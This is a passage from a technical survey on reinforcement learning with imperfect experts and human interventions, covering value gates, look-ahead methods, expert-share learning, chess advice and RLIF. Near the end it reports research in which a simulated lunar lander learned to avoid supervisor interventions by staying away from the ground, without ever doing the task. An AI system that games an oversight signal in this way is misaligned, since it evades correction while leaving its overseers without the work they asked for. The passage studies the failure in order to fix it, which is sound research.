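The choice of gate made little difference on the hopper but a very large one on the walker. In AGSA, though, the gate supplies the entire training signal, so a bad gate both hands over control at the wrong moments and trains the learner toward the wrong behavior. A learner that also receives task reward can use it to correct that behavior. TS2C is an intermediate case because its learner receives both the reward and a penalty that depends on the gate.

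The same experiments show how much imitation depends on the expert's performance. On the hopper, DAgger's learner scored 20, 39 and 71 with low-, medium- and high-performing experts, while AGSA's scored 94, 92 and 96. However, a program played the human in AGSA's tests and made its judgements by comparing task rewards and value functions. The gate therefore learned from judgements based on reward, although the learner never saw the reward itself.

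### Training beyond an imperfect expert

TS2C needs a task reward. Xue, An and Yan designed AGSA for settings without one, and did not compare it with TS2C. Other recent work on imperfect experts doesn't repeat the TS2C experiment either. It mostly changes what the learner does with the expert's help.

*UOPD* distinguishes two roles of a correction, changing what happens next in the current run and giving the learner an action to imitate. A suboptimal expert can be useful in the first role and harmful in the second. For instance, when an inexperienced learner is about to hit a slow vehicle, a cautious expert is right to brake and follow the vehicle. But if the learner imitates that choice every time it meets a slow vehicle, it will never overtake.

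A learner can use values to decide which corrections to imitate. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, train a small policy with help from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The small policy hands over when its own choice of action is too uncertain, whatever the consequences. The program carries out the model's action, then estimates its advantage A from the task reward. Its weight in the imitation training is

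exp(A/τ)

up to a maximum of 20, where τ sets how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

After training, the small policy acted alone, and in some tasks it outperformed the model that had taught it. So a learner can surpass its expert without a value gate if its training can distinguish good advice from bad. The filter works poorly at first because the critic needs examples of success before it can evaluate advice, so Bonetta and colleagues treat it as an optional refinement. Their method helped most when the model led the learner to rewards it would rarely have found by chance, and less when the model's actions produced little useful information. Evaluating advice after acting on it also can't undo a harmful action, which matters more when driving a car than when playing a card game.

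A weak expert can help a learner early in training but hold it back later, so the timing of the expert's withdrawal also matters. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) trains language-model agents with a weaker teacher. With help from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average success rate of 64.8 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent when it trained only on task outcomes. The larger model stayed near the teacher's ability if supervision never ended, and had too few successes to learn from if supervision ended too early.

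Huang and colleagues also reduce the expert's influence over time. Their expert learned in a simpler environment that rewarded it only for moving, so they didn't expect it to be good at the real task. Once the car gets too close to another vehicle, the expert drives for the rest of the run. The threshold for taking over rises as interventions become rarer. The learner's critic also adds a penalty for actions the expert would be unlikely to take, and the penalty shrinks as driving becomes safer. Compared with a safety-constrained version of PPO, the method raised average speed by 6.9 per cent and cut the crash rate by 75 per cent. The takeover rule, the penalty and a reweighting of the expert's data all contributed, so these results don't show how much the takeover rule achieved alone.

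On real robots, the expert is usually a person whose skill varies from one part of a task to another. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a robot hanging up a decorative Chinese knot. Human operators picked up the knot in much the same way every time but were inconsistent in the parts that needed precision. The paper's method, SiLRI, limits how far the learner's action can be from the average human action in each state. This limit is proportional to the spread of human actions in that state, so the learner must imitate people closely where they agree but may follow the task reward where they don't.

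SiLRI reached a 90 per cent success rate in at most half the time a leading rival method needed, and it succeeded on every attempt at some longer tasks. But the rule assumes that consistent behaviour is good behaviour. If every operator always followed the slow vehicle, their actions would have almost no spread, and the learner would have to follow it too. So although SiLRI can correct an inconsistent expert, a consistent bad habit limits the learner's performance about as much as it does under a disagreement gate.

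Researchers also still use disagreement gates with imperfect experts. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) simulates a human supervisor in MetaDrive with a trained expert that completes about 80 per cent of drives and crashes in about 10 per cent. The gate follows the same rule as EGPO's, so if avoiding one of the expert's crashes requires an action the expert would rarely choose, the gate can stop the learner from taking it.

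## Whose future behaviour should the value assume?

Q_E assumes that the expert takes over after one step, but under a gate the learner may stay in control, and after training there may be no expert. A value function's *continuation policy* is the policy it assumes will act after the step being judged. A gate that assumes the wrong continuation policy can make bad decisions even if its estimates of Q_E are perfect. For example, a dangerous plan looks safe if a strong expert would recover from it, and a good plan looks bad if the expert is too weak to carry it out.

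### Plans the expert could not finish

In the cautious expert example, where V_E = 10 and ε = 1, overtaking can be split into three steps: pulling out, drawing level and pulling back in. Suppose the learner can complete all three for a return of 15, but the expert can't. If the expert takes over just after the car has pulled out, it brakes in the overtaking lane with traffic coming up behind, so pulling out has a Q_E of 6. This is 4 below V_E, which is more than ε, so the gate blocks the pass.

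The complete pass beats the expert by 15 − 10 = 5. By the performance difference lemma, the gains and losses in Q_E − V_E along the way must therefore add up to 5 after discounting. Pulling out contributes −4, so the later steps contribute +9. They contribute this much because the expert would do poorly from the overtaking lane, and accelerating past the slow vehicle is much better. The gate would allow those later steps, but the car never reaches them because the gate vetoes pulling out.

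Raising the threshold to 4 would let the car pull out, but it would also let the learner lose up to 4 at every other decision. With γ = 0.9, the total permitted loss would be 40, four times the expert's value. The guarantee for the mixed policy holds either way, but the veto removes the chance to beat the expert.

TS2C's gate has the same weakness, since its critics estimate the value of the expert's own noisy driving. Its learners still surpassed their experts, presumably because the expert could take over halfway through many of the useful manoeuvres in those tasks without losing much.

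### Roads only the expert can drive

Ross and Bagnell describe the opposite error as a limitation of AggreVaTe. In their example, two roads lead to the goal. One is short and narrow with a cliff on either side, and the other is long and safe. The expert drives fast along the short road. No policy the learner can represent stays on the short road, but some can follow the long one. Suppose the returns are as follows.

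| Road | Expert drives | Learner drives |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | −50 |
| Long | 15 | 12 |

At the fork, V_E is 20. The learner proposes the long road, which has a Q_E of 15, calculated as if the expert drove the rest of the way. The gap is 5, so the gate overrides the learner, even though the long road is the one the learner can drive. If the learner had proposed the narrow road, the gap would have been zero and the gate would have let it go ahead.

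The override is right if the expert stays on call, because the gate will give the expert control again whenever the learner is about to do something dangerous on the narrow road, and the drive can earn a return close to 20. But if the expert will be withdrawn after training, the override is wrong and does lasting harm, because it keeps the learner off the road it most needs to practise.

In many cases the expert is available only some of the time. Suppose it is there on a share q of drives, nobody knows in advance which, and it does all the driving when it is there. The narrow road is then worth 20q − 50(1 − q) and the long road 15q + 12(1 − q), so the narrow road is better only when q is above about 0.93. If the expert misses one drive in ten, the long road is better, even though Q_E is still 5 higher for the narrow road.

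The same optimism misdirects training in AggreVaTe. The learner trains to choose actions after which the expert would do well, so it heads for the narrow road and eventually falls off. This is consistent with the method's bound, because no policy available to the learner can match the expert's choices on the narrow road, which makes the term e_class large. Ross and Bagnell call such cases pathological, but some version of the problem seems likely whenever a limited learner trains under a much more capable expert.

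An older method, SEARN, avoids this problem by having the current learner finish each run after the action being tested. Ross and Bagnell consider this impractical for imitation learning and note that people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's values anyway.

### Looking further ahead

One way to credit the learner for finishing its own plan is to delay the point at which the expert's value enters the calculation. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, do this with a training method called THOR. It adds up k steps of the learner's own rewards before relying on V_E:

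r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV_E(sₖ) − V_E(s₀)

With k = 1, the average of this sum is the negative of the value gap, and training on it amounts to AggreVaTe. As k grows without limit, the expert's later value drops out of the sum and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the pass takes three steps, the sum for pulling out is 6 − 10 = −4 when k is 1 and 15 − 10 = 5 when k is 3.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots prove how much looking further ahead can help. Let e be the gap between the value estimate and the value of an optimal policy. It includes both the expert's shortcomings and errors in estimating the expert's value. Up to constant factors, a policy that looks one step ahead can be γe/(1−γ) worse than the best policy, while one that looks k steps ahead is at most γᵏe/(1−γᵏ) worse. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier on e is 99 for one step, 9.5 for ten steps and 1.5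 for fifty.

The proof of the one-step result uses a simple example. At every step the driver chooses between a free state and a state that costs 1. The estimated future cost is slightly above 0.5 for the free state and slightly below 0.5 for the costly one. Each estimate is off by only about half a unit, but a driver who trusts them picks the costly state every time. Looking two steps ahead avoids this mistake, because the actual cost of 1 then outweighs the small difference between the estimates.

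For their experiments, they trained an expert, recorded its runs, fitted a value function to the recordings and discarded the expert. In swinging up a two-link pendulum, looking several steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead. In four tasks with continuous controls, including a simulated swimmer and a hopper, the one-step version learned very little, and good performance required looking ahead by about 20 to 30 per cent of the task's full length. The expert had trained until it stopped improving, but the recordings covered few states, so the one-step failures were probably due more to poor value estimates than to a weak expert.

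THOR trains a learner and never hands over control. A gate could use the same sum instead of Q_E, but it would have to predict k steps of the learner's driving before allowing the first step. The window must also be long enough. With k = 2, the car is still beside the slow vehicle when the expert takes over, and the score stays low. On the cliff road, the sum reflects the danger only if the learner would fall within k steps.

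### Comparing the expert with the learner

Another approach is to use the expert's value only where the expert would do better than the alternatives. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, begin with several imperfect experts who give conflicting advice. Their method, MAMBA, values each state by its best expert:

f(s) = max(V₁(s), V₂(s), …, V_K(s))

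They prove that a policy choosing the best one-step improvement on f does at least as well as every expert in every state. However, f assumes that one expert stays in control until the end. In an example from their appendix, one expert always turns left and the other always turns right, and each earns ½. Switching between them once earns ¾, and switching twice earns 1. At the start, f is ½ because neither expert's value includes the benefit of switching.

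MAMBA also blends short and long look-ahead. Write Gᵢ for the gain at step i, which is rᵢ + f(sᵢ₊₁) − f(sᵢ) without discounting. The score for the first action is

G₀ + λG₁ + λ²G₂ + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the immediate gain counts, and at λ = 1 everything that follows does. For the three-step pass with λ = 0.9, the −4 for pulling out and the +9 from the two later steps give a score between 3.3 and 4.1, assuming neither later step is a loss. Pulling out now looks worthwhile.

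Cheng and colleagues trained a learner with a single expert to balance a pole on a cart. With λ = 0, the learner beat its expert but fell short of the best possible score. It did best with λ = 0.9 and worst with λ = 0.5, so the setting needs testing. Adding strictly weaker experts to the pool sped up learning in other tasks, but less so in the more complex ones, where the learner had to estimate more value functions from the same number of runs.

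MAMBA's pool contains only experts, so f uses the best expert's value as the standard even in states where the learner is better than all of them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) adds the learner to the pool. In its method, RPI, the value of a state is the highest of the experts' values and the learner's own. The learner trains to improve on an expert where that expert's value is highest, and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning where its own value is highest.

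This helps with the pass, but only late in training. Once the learner can finish the manoeuvre, the overtaking lane is worth 15 instead of 6, and pulling out no longer looks like a mistake. Before that, the learner's own value for that lane is also low, so the learner has to discover the pass some other way.

On the cliff road, RPI still has the problem that Ross and Bagnell identified. The maximum value on the narrow road is the expert's 20, although the learner would earn −50. Look-ahead corrects this only if the fall comes soon. With λ = 0.9, as in both sets of experiments, a fall t steps after the fork counts 70 × 0.9ᵗ against choosing the narrow road. Choosing the long road loses 5 immediately, and the fall outweighs that only if it comes within about 25 steps. A learner that usually slips later would still be drawn towards the narrow road.

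RPI also accounts for uncertainty in its value estimates. In part of its training, the learner acts until a random step, and then whichever policy looks best from there finishes the run. An ensemble of five networks estimates each policy's value. To choose which policy finishes, the program adds one standard deviation to each expert's estimate and subtracts one from the learner's, so an expert usually finishes the run unless the learner is clearly better. Because a single policy finishes, the run also matches the assumption behind the value function. The program uses expert estimates more cautiously when it scores the learner's actions, and ignores the best expert's value if the standard deviation is above 0.5.

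RPI achieved the highest return on all eight simulated control and manipulation tasks, each with three experts, ahead of MAMBA and of PPO without an expert. On a cart-pole task, its return was 645 with all three experts and less than 600 with any one of them alone. Allowing for uncertainty when choosing who finishes the run improved the overall result by 40 per cent.

Robots that learn from people raise the same question, because the person who corrects the robot will eventually leave. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a human decides when to take over a robot arm, and the learner's critic then decides how much the correction should influence training. Since this critic assumes that the learner acts afterwards, it asks whether the learner itself could make use of the correction. The target for the correction's weight is

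σ( Q_L(s,a_H) − Q_L(s,a_L) )

where a_H is the human's action, a_L is what the learner would do now, Q_L is the learner's value function and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a person braked in the overtaking lane when the learner could finish the pass, Q_L might be 6 for braking and 15 for accelerating. The weight would then be almost zero, and the learner would not train to brake there.

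In the robot experiments, the only reward was 1 for success. Ignoring a bonus for randomness, the two values can therefore differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. Comparing the values can reduce the influence of a bad correction but can't eliminate it. A second training signal pushes the weight towards zero in states where nobody intervened.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Without help, the trained robot pressed a bell in 100 per cent of attempts, pushed a ball to its target in 70 per cent and moved a bag of sand in 68 per cent. SiLRI, which limits how far the learner may stray from typical human actions, scored 100, 46 and 66 per cent. Replacing the critic's comparison with a constant target of 0.5 left bell-pressing at 100 per cent but made it about a quarter slower, so on that task the comparison improved the movement but was not needed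 for success.

A second test bears more directly on continuation. In the sandbag task, the operators only moved the arm out of unsafe areas and didn't guide it back to a good path, so the learner had to find its own way to finish. Moving the arm to safety can be a useful correction even if the learner shouldn't copy it. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent, and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52.

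### Letting returns set the expert's share

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate value function for the expert. The method divides each run into blocks of k steps. At the start of each block, the program gives the whole block to the expert with probability p and to the learner otherwise. This probability, the expert's share, is a single number that the program adjusts during training to raise the return of the mixed policy.

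Let Q(s,E) be the expected return if the expert drives the block that starts in state s, and Q(s,L) the same for the learner. In both cases the mixed policy drives afterwards, with the same share p. The value of the state is the average over the draw:

V(s) = pQ(s,E) + (1−p)Q(s,L)

To see how the return changes with p, the program looks at each block's advantage, which is how much better the block turned out than V(s) predicted. Write A_E for the average advantage of an expert block and A_L for that of a learner block. The policy-gradient rule, a standard way to estimate such changes from samples, multiplies the advantage by 1/p after an expert block and by −1/(1−p) after a learner block. Expert blocks occur with probability p and learner blocks with probability 1−p, so the average is

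p · A_E/p − (1−p) · A_L/(1−p) = A_E − A_L

The gradient for p is the sum of this quantity over blocks, with later blocks discounted. The share rises while expert blocks yield more reward than learner blocks and falls once they yield less.

The continuation policy here is the mixed policy, which changes with p. Suppose that on the cliff road p is 0.5, the narrow road takes three more blocks after the fork, and the learner falls in any block it drives. The expert drives all three blocks with probability 1/8, so turning onto the narrow road is worth 20/8 − 50 × 7/8, or about −41. An expert block that takes that turn now scores far worse than a learner block that chooses the long road, which correctly pushes p down. A pass that the learner completes within one block also gets full credit, although a block boundary can still interrupt a pass.

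Block length matters because a single step rarely shows whether the expert or the learner performs better. In measurements with an untrained learner, the difference between the two was close to zero or even negative for single steps and became clearer in longer blocks. But longer blocks leave fewer comparisons in each batch. The best compromise was between about 75 and 300 steps, and Affinita and colleagues used 100 in the control tasks.

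Once the learner matches the expert, A_E − A_L is zero and nothing pushes p any lower. They therefore add a price for using the expert. The program maximises

J − cσp

where J is the mixed policy's return, σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages in the current batch and c is a constant, set to 0.3. The expert's share now rises only if its blocks are better by a clear margin. Without the price, the expert was still driving some blocks at the end of training in 13 of 25 control tasks. With c = 3, it was gone after an average of 0.6 million of the 20 million training steps, often before it had been much use. The learner also imitates the expert's actions during expert blocks, which would otherwise teach it nothing directly.

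The tests covered 34 simulated tasks, 25 in movement control and 9 in grid worlds with rare rewards. The experts were imperfect and averaged about 60 per cent of the best final return in the control tasks. The table shows how many steps a typical learner needed to reach three quarters of the best final return on a task, and how its final return compared with the best method's.

| Method | Median steps (millions) | Final return (best method = 1) |
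|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 | 0.958 |
| Expert drives the opening of each run, for less and less time | 5.8 | 0.889 |
| Behaviour cloning, then PPO | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Share falls to zero over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 0.849 |
| Share falls to zero over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 0.860 |
| PPO without an expert | 11.9 | 0.665 |

The fixed schedules use the same blocks and the same imitation, so comparing against them comes closest to isolating the benefit of learning the share. In the control tasks, about four fifths of the difference in final return between the learned share and the 2.5-million-step schedule comes from three tasks with a simulated humanoid, where that schedule's learner scored almost nothing. The schedules also start with the expert in control for every block, while the learned share starts at one half, and this difference may explain some of the learned share's advantage.

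A separate test shows that the expert's share depends on the expert's quality. On one task, Affinita and colleagues gave the expert increasingly inaccurate models of the weights it was moving. The expert's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps with the correct model and after 2.2 million with the worst one.

In one of their experiments, a vehicle must cross a frozen lake full of holes, on ice that sometimes turns its acceleration by 90 degrees. The only reward is for reaching the far side. The expert plans the shortest route without accounting for the slipping, and always falls in. The learner trained with this expert still crossed in 98.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 per cent for the best rival method. PPO alone never left the start.

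An ordinary value gate would not help here. The expert earns nothing from the start, so V_E is zero, no action can have a positive gap, and the learner would keep control and stay where it is. With a learned share of control, the expert still has control some of the time while there is no reward to compare, and the learner picks up the route by imitating the expert. It can then learn from reward how to avoid the holes.

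This gate's weakness is that it ignores the state. Suppose half of all blocks begin on open road, where the learner earns 3 more than the expert, and half at junctions, where the expert earns 2 more. The learner is ahead by 0.5 on average, so the expert's share falls everywhere, including at junctions. The draw can also put an untrained learner in control for a hundred steps beside a cliff. The gate ignores the state by design, so that expert and learner blocks start from the same mix of states and can be compared fairly. It suits a simulator where crashes do little harm and the aim is a learner that will drive alone, but it offers no protection on a real road.

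### Advice for a player who carries on alone

Chess is well suited to testing the continuation problem because a strong program can suggest a move and then leave a weaker human to play on. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* compares advising the move ranked highest by Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, with advising the move that has the highest expected result if the human continues at their usual level. Stockfish evaluates moves assuming near-perfect play follows. An attack may win for Stockfish but lose for a beginner who misses the next move, in which case a plainer move is better advice.

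To estimate human values, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, with the player's rating as an input. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings and had the model play the games out. Following advice based on human values won more games than following Stockfish's advice at every rating. The advantage was more than 2 percentage points for near-beginners rated 800 and about 0.3 points for strong players rated 2400, whose play is closer to what Stockfish assumes.

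These simulations use the same model to choose the advice and to judge it, so a test with people matters more. Twenty players took part in 600 games, each starting from a position where the program had already made one move. For players rated below 2000, the human-value move led to significantly better results than either Stockfish's move or the move a human had originally played. In the lowest-rated group, its advantage over Stockfish's move exceeded 35 percentage points. The strongest players' results showed no difference, although the model had predicted one of at least 20 points.

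The researchers had picked positions where the model expected a large advantage, so these figures are weak evidence about an average game. The players also could not refuse the advice. Even so, the experiment shows that the strongest move can be the wrong one to give someone who can't follow it up. *DICE* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tutoring. It simulates how a student would continue with and without a hint, and counts only the difference as the hint's value.

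When a player receives a single correction, the value should assume that a human plays the rest of the game. With repeated corrections, the human and the program both make later moves, so the value depends on the gate it is supposed to control. The chess researchers ignored this dependence and kept using the human values. This still beat Stockfish's advice when the program made up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5 per cent for players rated 2400. Above those shares, so much strong play followed each move that it was more accurate to assume strong play throughout, as Stockfish does.

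A simpler response is to limit the interventions so that the original assumption stays roughly true. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller for software agents on the results of single interventions, where the original agent finishes the task after each one. In use, the controller can intervene repeatedly, which those results don't cover. The method therefore returns control to the agent permanently when the controller proposes the same kind of step three times in a row. But any different proposal restarts the count, so a controller that alternates between two kinds of step can keep overriding the agent until the task ends.

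## What if the expert judges better than it acts?

A value gate relies on one expert both to judge the learner's actions and to supply better ones. People are often better at judging than at acting. A passenger who can't drive can still tell that the car is too close to the one in front. Someone steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse may see at once that the gripper will miss but fumble the correction.

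Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, because braking late is better than not braking. But a learner that copies the correction, as in HG-DAgger, learns to brake hard at the last moment. It should learn to slow down earlier, which the driver never demonstrated.

Measurements of people support the distinction. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and used a strong trained policy to estimate how long the task would take to finish after each action. The task took 3.16 times as many steps to finish after an average correction as after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 for recorded demonstrations. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending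 on the participant.

### Training on the decision to intervene

The method of Luo and colleagues, RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), doesn't train the learner to imitate corrections. It uses the expert's decision to intervene as the reward:

1. The program stores a few recorded runs of the task, with a reward of 0 at every step, and trains a first learner on them.
2. The learner acts while the expert watches. The expert can take over at any step, act for a few steps and hand control back, several times in one run.
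3. The program gives −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step.
4. The program stores all the steps, including the expert's, trains the learner on them by reinforcement learning, and returns to step 2.

Unlike TS2C, RLIF gives the learner the penalty but no task reward. It trains the learner with RLPD, a version of Soft Actor-Critic that can learn from a mix of old recordings and new experience.

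Suppose the safety driver brakes ten steps after the car should have begun to slow. The −1 reward goes to the last step before the takeover, but the learner's value function propagates it to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, maintaining speed ten steps earlier is worth −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. If easing off at that point avoids the takeover, it is worth 0, so the learner comes to prefer it.

Because penalties accumulate as the learner drives, RLIF can partly correct for a judge who assumes too much skill. At the fork near the cliff, a judge who thinks like a skilled driver objects once if the learner takes the long road. On the narrow road, the judge objects every time the learner drifts towards the edge. If that happens two or three times soon after the fork, the long road has the smaller total penalty.

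However, the learner receives the same penalty of 1 for every mistake, whether the value gap is 6 or 140. A learner that only minimises interventions would therefore favour one intervention for a near-collision over two for clumsy lane changes.

### A simulated judge

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a rule for when an expert steps in. They give the expert a policy π_E for acting and a separate *reference value function*, Q_ref, for judging. Q_ref belongs to a reference policy, π_ref, which may be much better than π_E. The probability of an intervention in state s is

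β, if Q_ref(s,a_E) > Q_ref(s,a_L) + ε

1 − β, otherwise

where a_E is the action the expert would take and a_L is the learner's. With β = 0.95, the expert misses one bad action in twenty and interrupts one acceptable action in twenty.

In practice they used a relative threshold, with the expert likely to step in when the learner's action was worth less than 97 per cent of the expert's. This makes the rule stricter where little is at stake, since the tolerated loss is 3 when the expert's action is worth 100 and 0.3 when it is worth 10. The rule also works only when values are positive. If the expert's action is worth −100, the threshold is −97, so the expert would be likely to step in when the learner's action is worth −98, even though that is better than the expert's own action.

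The judge compares the learner with the expert, not with the best available action. Suppose the best action is worth 80, the expert's 60 and the learner's 65. The judge leaves the learner in control, which makes sense because the expert would do worse. But the learner gets no sign that its action was worth 15 less than the best one.

### What the theorem promises

Luo and colleagues bound how far the trained learner can fall short of an optimal policy. Subtracting the optimal return from both sides gives an equivalent statement about the learner's own return:

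J(π_L) ≥ max{J(π_ref), J(π_E)} − εd/(1−γ)

Here d is the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's, or the share on which it differs from the reference policy's, whichever is larger. The theorem assumes that β is above one half and that the learner collects as much intervention reward as any policy can. It also assumes that the judge would have no reason to interrupt either the reference policy or the expert.

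The learner should therefore do about as well as the better of the two policies. With ε = 0.1, d = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it can fall short by at most 0.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will improve on both.

The proof, however, uses a stricter judge than the experiments do. It rejects the learner's action if that action is more than ε worse than the reference policy's action according to Q_ref, or more than ε worse than the expert's action according to the expert's own values. By the performance difference lemma, a learner that avoids rejection satisfies the bound.

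The theorem can fail with the judge from the experiments. For example, the expert might always stand still on the road where following earns 1 per step and standing still earns 0. If the learner also stands still, the judge measures no gap between them and intervenes only by chance, so the learner earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a reference policy that follows earns 10, and for ε = 0.1 and d = 1 the theorem guarantees the learner at least 9.

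The stricter judge rules out this example, but it also rules out the case that motivated the method, an expert who judges well but acts badly. If that judge never has reason to interrupt the expert, then each of the expert's actions is within ε of the reference policy's, and by the same lemma the expert's return must be nearly as high as the reference policy's. The theorem therefore applies mainly to experts who both judge and act well.

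Luo and colleagues also conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because their bound for DAgger contains only J(π_E) instead of the maximum. This gives RLIF the better guarantee, but it doesn't prove that RLIF performs at least as well. Their version of DAgger also trains on the intervention reward, whereas standard DAgger imitates the expert.

### Weak experts with a strong judge

The case for RLIF therefore rests on experiments. In the simplest, the learner has to follow a particular route from one corner of a 36-square grid to another. After 20 rounds of interventions, its policy matched the best route, but its estimates of what each square was worth didn't match the true values.

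The main simulations used a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robotic hand that turns a pen to a target position. Luo and colleagues trained experts of different quality for each task. The table gives success rates for the pen task and scores for the other two, where 100 matches a strong reference policy. In the random version of RLIF, the expert intervened at random moments.

| Task | Expert | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger |
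|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With value-based interventions, the hopper reached 108 under an expert that scored only about 15. (The paper's discussion attributes this result to the walker.) HG-DAgger's learner reached 25. The timing of interventions mattered most clearly for the walker with the weakest expert, where the score fell from 103 to 19 in the random control. Timing hardly mattered for the hopper with the middling expert.

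The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because the two methods differed in both trigger and training. In the HG-DAgger runs, the expert stepped in when its action differed enough from the learner's, so that learner never benefited from Q_ref. When both methods received random interventions, they averaged about the same on the pen (35 for RLIF and 38 for HG-DAgger) and on the walker (67 for both). RLIF led only on the hopper, by 91 to 51. Much of RLIF's advantage in the table therefore seems to come from using Q_ref to decide when the expert intervenes.

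The learners also had a source of skill besides the weak expert. Each started with recordings from a strong policy: 50 runs each for the pen and the hopper, and 10 for the walker. Behaviour cloning on the recordings alone scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks, with the 65 on the hopper. HG-DAgger scored well below that on the hopper with the two weaker experts, so copying their corrections undid part of what the recordings had taught. RLIF treats the recordings as behaviour that nobody objected to, which may explain why even random penalties sometimes produced a good learner. None of the simulations on these three tasks tested RLIF without the recordings.

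Luo and colleagues describe RLIF as two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants, but by their own averages the ratio is 1.4 for the pen, 1.5 for the walker and 2.1 for the hopper. Copying works well when the expert is excellent. With the strongest walker expert, HG-DAgger with frequent random interventions scored 113, slightly above RLIF's 109.

### Weak judges

In a separate test on the walker, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the judge by training Q_ref on data from policies that scored about 10, 60 or 110. They combined each version with the three experts.

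| Expert | Judge from a 10% policy | Judge from a 60% policy | Judge from a 110% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Middling | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| Weak | 34 | 67 | 103 |

With the best judge, the expert's skill changed the learner's score by less than 10 points. With the worst judge, replacing the strong expert with the weak one lowered the score by 45 points, though this figure is rough because results with the strong expert varied so much between runs. A better judge helped every learner, and it tripled the score of the learner with the weak expert.

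The right-hand column is identical to the walker's value-based results in the main comparison, so those results came from a nearly optimal judge. RLIF relaxes the requirement that the expert act well, but the expert still has to recognise bad actions accurately. The learner needs no task reward, but the simulated judge needs knowledge of the task, and a human supervising in its place would have to supply that knowledge themselves.

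Luo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, with a person watching and taking over by touching a 3D mouse. The robot had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The learner saw only camera images and started from five poor recorded demonstrations per task. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts with the peg. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 out of 20 attempts.

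These results show that a person's interventions can be informative enough to train a robot on short tasks, where each attempt lasts at most five seconds. They don't establish whether the person intervened as the value-based rule would have.

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

RLIF gives a learner no reason to finish a task if it can avoid interventions some other way. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stepped in only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

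They explain the failure by considering all the policies that provoke as few interventions as possible. If the supervisor objects to every departure from one optimal policy, only that policy remains, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well. But a supervisor who objects only to a single dangerous action leaves many policies, most of which may be useless. They measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in task return between any two of the remaining policies. If that difference is small, avoiding interventions is nearly enough to do the task well.

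RLIF trains with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards randomness, so it favours the most random of the remaining policies. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight on the randomness bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF selects the policy that behaves as randomly as possible without triggering interventions. Apart from the incentive to avoid interventions, nothing in the training steers the policy towards the goal.

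In RLIF, a higher threshold ε therefore tolerates larger losses and also removes the penalties that would have taught the learner to avoid them. On the road where the learner loses 1 for each step it stands still, a judge with ε = 1 intervenes only by chance, so training does not teach the learner to move. In simulated tests with value-based interventions, Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF worked well at low thresholds but did worse as the threshold rose and when interventions came late.

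Their alternative, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), starts from an earlier policy π₀, such as one trained by behaviour cloning. It penalises both interventions and departures from π₀:

−I − ω · D_KL(π_L, π₀)

where I is 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state, and ω sets how much departures matter. Among policies that avoid interventions, RIFT therefore prefers one that resembles π₀. Its lander learned to land.

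RIFT works only if π₀ contains useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from RIFT when they started with a policy that was trained only on interventions and succeeded almost half the time. Their supervisor was a program that stopped each run without correcting the learner. This made the test harder than the original RLIF experiments, because RLIF normally stores the expert's corrections, which can show the learner useful places to go.

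### How RLIF performs in later comparisons

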